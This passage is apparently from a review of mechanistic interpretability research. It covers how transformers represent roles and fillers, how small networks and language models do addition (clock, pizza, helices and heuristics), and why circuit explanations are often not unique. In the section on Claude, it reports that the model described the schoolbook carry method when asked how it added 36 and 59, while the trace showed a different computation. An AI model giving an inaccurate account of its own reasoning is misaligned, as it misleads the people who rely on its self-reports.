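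The mechanism could also change during training without a change in accuracy. When a transformer trained with a vocabulary of 100 words and only two rules reached 95% accuracy on new sequences, overwriting the code switched just 5% of its answers. Li and Webb think the network was relying on simple statistics about the words at that stage. The share of switched answers rose sharply with much longer training. When another network was trained with the same vocabulary but ten rules, 95% of its answers switched as soon as it was accurate.

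### A rule traced from input to output

Lake and Baroni's invented language allows a harder test, because its functions can rearrange and repeat their arguments. In *Circuit explained* (2026), Tang, Lake and Jazayeri trained a small transformer on a simplified version of the language, and it answered 94% of 2,000 new puzzles correctly. They also worked out how information passes between its attention heads. One part of the network reads the examples and the question, and another writes the answer one colour at a time.

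Suppose the examples say that A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The question is "A S B". The circuit works in three steps:

1. *Unbind.* Pink belongs to D, the third symbol in "B S D", and blue belongs to B, the first. The output "pink blue pink" therefore becomes "third, first, third".
2. *Rebind.* In the question, A is first and B is third. The network now links "first" to red and "third" to blue.
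3. *Produce.* It goes through "third, first, third" and writes the colour linked to each position, which gives "blue red blue".

The network reads the definition of S afresh in every puzzle and has no separate code for what S means. It applies the same three steps to other functions. This is a rule in a strong sense, because positions act as variables and the procedure is the same whichever colours fill them. When Tang and colleagues edited the relevant activations, the output changed as they had predicted.

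This description simplifies the network, because Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that could account for the behaviour and left out others that did the same job. The main output head attended to the correct colour over 90% of the time for the first three colours of an answer, and two other heads partly took over after that. The new puzzles used combinations of symbols and functions that did not appear in training, but the individual functions may have. The circuit shows how a transformer can apply a rule, but it is not yet known whether large language models work in the same way.

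### Writing a network's vectors as a formula

The studies so far follow particular heads. In their 2026 work on symbolic structure, McCoy and colleagues instead ask how a network's vectors store which filler is in which role. They use Smolensky's tensor product representation with two additions:

vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The part in brackets is Smolensky's sum of grids, one for each pair of filler fᵢ and role rᵢ. The matrix W then stretches and rotates this sum, and b shifts it by a fixed amount.

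A small example shows why W and b can hide the structure. Let the letters A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum for the pair CA is then (3, 1). Let W turn any (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), and let b be (5, 0).

| Pair | Sum | Final vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CA | (3, 1) | (9, 2) |
| BA | (2, 1) | (8, 1) |
| CB | (3, 2) | (10, 1) |
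| BB | (2, 2) | (9, 0) |

The letters are not recognisable in the last column, but replacing C with B in first place changes the final vector by (−1, −1), whatever the second letter is. An experimenter who knows the formula can therefore make this replacement in any pair by adding (−1, −1) to the final vector, even if that pair was not used to find the formula.

For a real network, the researchers choose a set of roles and train the formula to reproduce the network's vectors as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still answers correctly. In ten small networks that reverse lists of letters, the formula succeeded at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It did badly when it recorded only which letters were present. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours,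 did worse than the successful scheme with 21, so a good fit doesn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

### Replacing and editing the vectors of GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three sentence-rewriting tasks. They replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input, at every token and every layer, and left the vectors for the fixed instructions unchanged. The most successful formula treats each token's vector as representing that token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles. With this formula, accuracy stayed close to the model's own on all six tasks, and the largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

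The researchers' edits to single fillers and roles succeeded about 90% of the time. These edits are a better test of whether the parts work separately, which replacing everything at once doesn't show. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in the sum −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the clause then had to change from singular to plural.

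Some edits changed only the vectors of the token concerned, not its traces in later tokens. These edits could usually replace one filler with another but were much less effective at changing a role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place and spread information about structure over many tokens.

The formula could fit well even if the network had an unrelated code for every pair, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs when they trained the formula and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could place the familiar fillers but would place the others at random. With n unfamiliar pairs, the probability of placing them all correctly would be 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs. On every task except arithmetic, the formula did much better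 than chance when an input contained several unfamiliar pairs.

GPT-OSS may have been trained on all these combinations, because the researchers withheld them only from the formula. The test shows that the model's codes are built from reusable parts, but not that the model can handle a combination absent from its training data.

### What a good approximation proves

A formula can preserve a model's answers and still leave out much of what its vectors contain. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of formula to the vectors that three language models produced at the full stop of simple sentences. It accounted for at least 60% of the variation in each model's vectors. The rest could be noise, or it could matter for other tasks.

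McCoy and colleagues' best evidence for approximate symbols comes from a separate small network they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vector at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the original vectors and 96% from the formula's versions, although it was trained only on the originals. The formula seems to have removed noise from a structure that was already there. I find this more persuasive than the high accuracy of the replacement alone, but it doesn't show that GPT-OSS itself uses that structure.

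A good fit also doesn't show which roles the network uses. If a network counts positions only from the left, a formula whose roles count from both ends can still fit it perfectly, with the count from the right having no effect. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several other schemes for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula. They claim only that the vectors combine fillers and roles in some systematic way.

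Probing does not provide fully independent support either, because a successful probe and a successful formula can be evidence of the same structure. Zhang and McCoy point out that a linear probe for the subject of a sentence does the same thing as the operation that recovers a filler from its role. They built probes directly from a fitted formula, and these performed about as well as ordinary probes.

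The most important limit of this work is that it gives strong evidence for roles and fillers in GPT-OSS, but much weaker evidence that the model applies rules to them. For the tasks in GPT-OSS, the researchers used their own parser to determine which word was the subject and which the object before they applied the formula. The formula doesn't explain how the model identifies the subject and object, or how it gets from the stored numbers in a sum to the answer. Separate roles don't show that the model uses rules, because a heuristic could also read its input from them.

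### Answers without a visible middle step

Questions that combine two facts show that a model doesn't always use the intermediate variable one would expect. Consider the question of which language people speak in the country where the Colosseum stands. The obvious procedure has two steps:

Colosseum → Italy → Italian

The model computes an intermediate value z = f(x), here the country, and then the answer y = g(z), here the language. Models sometimes answer both simpler questions correctly but fail on the combined one. A system with a reliable rule for combining any two such steps should not fail in this way.

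In 2025, researchers looked for the middle answer in models' activations while the models answered questions of this form. They could detect it before the final answer on some questions, but on others the model answered correctly with no detectable sign of it. This was most common when adding roughly the same vector to the representation of each starting item led to its final answer. If the step from "Colosseum" to "Italian" resembles the step from "Eiffel Tower" to "French", a model can find the language without representing the country.

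When the method didn't detect a middle answer, the model might still have stored one in a form that the method couldn't read. The model also might not have used the middle answers that the method did detect. Still, the link with the arrangement of the vectors gives a plausible reason why some questions would need only one step.

When the prompt includes examples, models may be more likely to go through the middle step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that on tasks with an unstated connecting concept, a model identified the concept and then combined the steps in order. The two sets of tasks differ in too many ways to say whether the examples caused this. But the results show that a variable found in a model on one task may be missing on another, even when both tasks seem to require the same two steps.

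## Addition: one skill, several mechanisms

Replacing a number in one of GPT-OSS's sums changes its answer as expected, but this doesn't show how the model adds. Addition is a good task for studying this because the right answer is clear and researchers can test every pair of small numbers. They have found several mechanisms, including different ones in networks that give identical answers.

### Adding with angles

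One of the most complete accounts concerns a small network that only adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of such numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right.

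Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. With this smaller modulus, the network's method would work as follows:

1. *Turn the numbers into angles.* Each number n becomes an angle of 30n degrees, stored as a cosine and a sine. The number 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0).
2. *Add the angles.* The network combines the coordinates using two identities from trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.5, 0.87), which is an angle of 60°.
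3. *Score every possible answer.* Each candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The number 2 is at 60°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network repeats the calculation on other circles, where the numbers are in a different order. On a circle with steps of 150° instead of 30°, the neighbours 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbours 0. The next-highest total is 1, for the numbers 0 and 4.

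For modulus 113, the main network used five circles, and its score for a candidate c was close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each αₖ is a fixed weight. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the five key frequencies from the network's scores reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons, the units of its multilayer perceptron, with simple trigonometric formulas. Its accuracy didn't change.

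The network computes with a rule, because it performs the same operation on every pair of numbers. But each of the 113 numbers needs its own learned place on the circles, so the network couldn't add a number that never appeared in its training data.

### Grokking

The network memorised its training examples before it learned this method. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported that a network can fit its training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new cases, then become accurate on those cases after much more training. The paper named this effect grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

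Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They tested each version with only the key frequencies and again without them. Training had three phases:

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples and doesn't use the key frequencies | Low |
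| 1,400 to 9,400 | The method with angles gradually takes over on the training examples | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

The method behind the improvement on new pairs had been developing for thousands of passes, although the improvement looked sudden. Weight decay seems to drive the change by shrinking the weights, because the method with angles works with smaller weights than the memorised answers need. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. They learned to generalise without the long delay when they had enough training data.

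The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if its training continues on far fewer examples.

During the middle phase, the network contained both stored answers and a growing rule. It got every training example right throughout, so tests on those examples alone would have shown no change.

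### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also reach full accuracy by different rules. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They use the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues found. A clock network adds angles by multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues trained another network whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight, and it reached full accuracy with a different method, the "pizza".

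A pizza network starts with numbers on a circle, then finds the midpoint between the two it has to add. With modulus 12, the midpoint between 8 and 6 is in the direction of 210°. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which have the same sum, is in the direction of 30°, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. In a simplified version, a midpoint (x, y) becomes

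(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2)

For 8 and 6, the midpoint (−0.75, −0.43) becomes (0.32, 0.61), which is at an angle of 63°. The nearest number is 2, at 60°. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.

The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some are close, and the network makes up for this by using several circles. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

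The two methods produce the same answers but different scores. For a circle with frequency w, they are:

| Method | Score for candidate c |
| --- | --- |
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

The extra factor makes a pizza network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit most of the data and still describe the wrong procedure.

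The researchers could make either method more likely by varying the strength of attention and the width of the network, and some networks seemed to combine both methods. Others used neither the clock nor the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out in detail how the rest add.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are the same when described in less detail, because both approximate a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency favours a set of roughly evenly spaced candidate answers, and only the right answer fits all the groups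 well. On this view, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely their steps are described.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token.

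The researchers first patched activations from one problem into another to find the components that matter for the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the multilayer perceptrons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. On average, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for high performance, although the important neurons partly differed between operations.

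The researchers then recorded when each important neuron was active and which answers it made more likely. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder or to the size of one input. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

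No single heuristic determines the answer, but several together can. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers it favours, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 contains 31 candidates. Only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 is below 165. If other neurons favour numbers ending in 8 and results below 165, 158 would receive support from all of them and score highest.

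To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. This lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of heuristics, but in total those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

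Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also found no sign of grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the heuristics developed gradually and already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. However, the researchers chose the types of heuristic themselves, so neurons that look unrelated in their scheme could belong to a larger pattern.

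### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a pattern in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period 10, numbers return to the same position every 10 steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix, because a point that moves round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix.

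In 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 represents the last digit. On it, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending halfway round, where numbers ending in 5 lie. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. That identifies the answer, but 95 and 96 are less than 4° apart on this circle. They are 180° apart on the circle with period 2, which separates odd from even.

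Kantamneni and Tegmark tested sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted a helix to GPT-J's vectors for the first number, then patched the fitted version into a different sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the answer to the original sum by 7.2, while patching in the real vector raised it by 8.3. An alternative curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1. The helix worked less well for multiplication and integer division, where the models may use further structure.

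In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers described the activity of the most important 1% of neurons with formulas based on these helices. The formulas kept about 75% of the performance that the neurons' real activity achieved.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method, but their evidence is stronger for the helix than for the clock. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and a network using the pizza method also starts and ends with circles. They accept that the clock may be one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence.

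### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's perceptrons with a substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute consists of "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons, and the researchers can follow how one feature activates another.

The trace had two main paths. In one, which estimated the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

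When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace of the sum showed no such procedure. Claude probably learned the rule it stated from explanations in its training text, but it computed the sum in a different way.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in other contexts, including a list of academic references where the model had to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This suggests a reusable operation rather than a stored answer to 36 + 59.

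The researchers traced individual cases, so they don't report what percentage of additions their explanation covers. Anthropic acknowledges that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model, and the substitute may differ from the perceptrons it replaces.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement, because the study that found heuristics and the study that found the helix both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which examined Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that they were partly describing the same thing at different levels. It found 28 neurons in layer 18 that addition relies on heavily. Disabling them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer's perceptron instead left accuracy at 86%.

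Each of the 28 neurons responds at regular intervals as the sum increases. One, for example, is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to a circle with the same period. The outputs of the neurons in a group add as vectors, and the resulting vector points to the sum's place on that circle. Neurons that look like heuristics on their own are therefore parts of a calculation with circles. Disabling just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

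The same neurons also help with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Some of its mistakes came from the conversion. When it got a month question wrong, patching its activations into an ordinary addition problem often showed that it had found the right sum. The model thus uses one procedure for several tasks, which is hard to explain if it has a separate collection of shortcuts for each.

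This doesn't fully reconcile the accounts. Feucht and colleagues studied one layer of one model, and they may have missed neurons with longer periods. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 might be part of a long wave or a separate shortcut. Researchers could test this by checking whether its activity rises again at regular intervals over a wider range of numbers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

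### When shortcuts add up to a rule

Two shortcuts that are unreliable alone can together add exactly, without carrying. Suppose one path estimates a sum to within 4 of the right answer, and another always finds the last digit. The estimate alone is usually wrong, and the last digit alone leaves about 20 candidates for sums up to 198. But numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the candidate nearest the estimate is always correct.

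If the estimate gets less accurate for larger numbers, this system will start to make errors of exactly 10, the same kind of error a pupil makes by forgetting to carry into the tens column. Neither the correct answers nor these mistakes would show which method the system used.

Whether to call a mechanism "heuristics" or "an algorithm" is therefore partly a matter of degree. It depends on how many cases each part covers, how well the parts fit together and how wide a range of inputs the whole procedure handles. Nanda's network, as a whole, applies one scheme to every pair of numbers it can represent. Llama's neurons share much of a scheme, but the model still gets some sums wrong. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that general mechanisms and cruder heuristics coexist in a language model, so researchers should ask which of them performs a particular task.

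Longer numbers are a harder test than those in the language-model studies above, which were short enough to fit in one token. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add numbers digit by digit and verified its whole procedure, including rare cases. Large models seem less exact. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that they represent the carry as a continuous quantity and round it imperfectly. If the columns to the right come to 0.999 of a carry, a little noise could turn it into a full one. *Close enough?* (2026), a review of this work, says that such noise tends to make a digit wrong by one in sums of about ten digits.

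Training data may explain part of the difference. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication can develop an explicit code for the carry if the digits are in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics in large models, because their training text never required them to learn a systematic way to carry.

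## How far internal evidence settles the mechanism

Researchers studying addition all looked inside networks, but they described some of the same neurons both as separate heuristics and as parts of a circle. Internal evidence rules out many accounts that fit a model's behaviour equally well, but it can still leave several possible.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations remain in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs (A and B), two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both results are true.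 Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check that at least one is true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same output but have different intermediate values, so looking inside the network might show which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies researchers normally follow.

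In the circuit-first approach, the researchers deleted parts of the network and measured the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the remaining circuit disagrees with the full network. They found 85 circuits with an error of zero. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. There are so many partly because a neuron's activity is a number, and the researchers have to choose the cut-off above which it counts as 1 rather than 0. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron would be interpreted as "or" with a cut-off of 0.25, and as "and" with a cut-off of 0.75.

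Méloux and colleagues also started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to the algorithm and the network in parallel. For example, one algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both values are 1. Inputs of 0 and 0 give an output of 0, as do inputs of 1 and 1. But if the value for "A or B" in the first run is replaced with the value from the second, both intermediate values are 1 and the algorithm outputs 1. If the researcher has found the right neurons, patching them in the same way should also make the network output 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. With just two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons with perfect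 accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Across networks trained on various logical operations, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the count, up to about four operations.

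### How different are the explanations?

Some of these explanations are nearly the same. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 12 algorithm-first matches, which belong to four algorithms. Two algorithms use the same pairs of neurons and differ only in how the neurons are labeled. In one, the labels are "A or B" and "not both". In the other, they are "neither" and "both", which is the same information with 0 and 1 exchanged. Other matches differ only in which of two neurons holds "A or B", because the network has a spare copy. The circuit-first readings vary more, but they only had to fit the neurons' activity, not pass interchange interventions.

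We may also be unable to learn much about language models from networks this small. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. Their results give reasons to expect either outcome, since a language model is much wider than these networks but also learns far more tasks.

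Another reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, so it doesn't matter if several do. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works when the remaining explanations agree on the point at issue. The clock and pizza methods both add with angles, for example, so someone who only wants to know whether a network has memorised its sums needn't choose between them. The reply fails if one remaining explanation is a rule and another is a collection of stored cases.

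Researchers can also adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states or to include causal grounds for leaving some out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because this could mean rejecting an entirely different explanation over a single extra neuron.

### Many circuits in one language model

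The same problem appears in language models. In a standard test, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete such sentences when the rest of the model is switched off, and penalised each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. Two of the circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections.

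Chen and colleagues conclude that a model contains many mechanisms for one task. Their figures also suggest a more cautious reading, that the search may have assembled some working circuits from parts that the full model uses in other ways. Removing circuit A from the full model leaves 1,193 of circuit B's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, so B doesn't take over when A is gone.

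Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They used some prompts with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, but the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and activations from one kind of prompt worked in the other. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so some of the differences came from the search itself.

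A method that could not detect real differences would give the same result. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. They confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same method detected the difference.

Evidence from circuits also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent but looked much alike for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

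Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, using questions with an unstated middle step, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. When Yavuz patched in the neurons' activity from a question about the middle step, the models began their answer with that step ("France" instead of "Paris") in 26 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, probably because a weaker effect was then enough to reverse the preference.

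### When a patch creates the effect it finds

Patching can also make a network do something it wouldn't do by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit holds the number but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third passes the number on to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and an experimenter patches in activity from a run on 5. Replacing only the third unit's activity gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which correctly identifies the third unit as the one that carries the number to the output.

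Researchers often patch along a direction, a weighted combination of units, because networks spread information over many units. Suppose the direction combines the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to both. The hidden units are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch changes the output just as the correct one did, but through a unit that is inactive in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

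They found a similar effect in GPT-2 with the sentences about Mary and John. They used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that carry the position of the repeated name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference was eliminated.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
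| Whole perceptron in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in that perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened the right answer, so the large effect of one direction inside it is suspicious. Most of that effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no route to the output. They consider the direction in the full vector genuine and supported this view with further experiments.

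In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test can rule out a correct direction. In the network with three units, removing the disconnected part from the third unit's direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

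That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the output 5 again. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one direction can affect the output of a single-output network. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, though it may in a larger one.

Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. A patch that switches 4.2% of answers is weak evidence for any mechanism. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should fit a direction to many examples and test it on others.

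Both groups found the information about the name's position in the full vector after layer 8, and hardly any in the perceptron. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than patching the whole vector. A learned direction can therefore exaggerate a real effect as well as produce a spurious one. Méloux and colleagues note that part of the dispute is about goals. A dormant pathway is useful for steering a model but misleads anyone trying to learn how the model normally works.

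### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The directions in this dispute are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, including nonlinear ones. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network that performs the task.

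The reason lies in two of the assumptions, which are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. A flexible enough translation can then identify the exact input, carry out the algorithm itself to find the output after a swap, and supply activations that the network only has to turn into that output.

Sutter and colleagues also achieved perfect alignment in practice, without assuming that the network can do the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% with Pythia models whose weights were random. One of these models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. The fit of linear translations followed the model's actual performance more closely.

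One remedy is to allow only linear translations. McCoy and colleagues' formula is linear, so the theorem does not undermine the evidence for approximate symbols in GPT-OSS. But networks may store some information nonlinearly, and a linear method could miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the translation should be.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

Testing the same translation on an untrained network is a useful control, because an explanation of a skill shouldn't fit just as well when the network lacks that skill. Results can also depend on what replaces the neurons' activity. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing their activity with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed these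 neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

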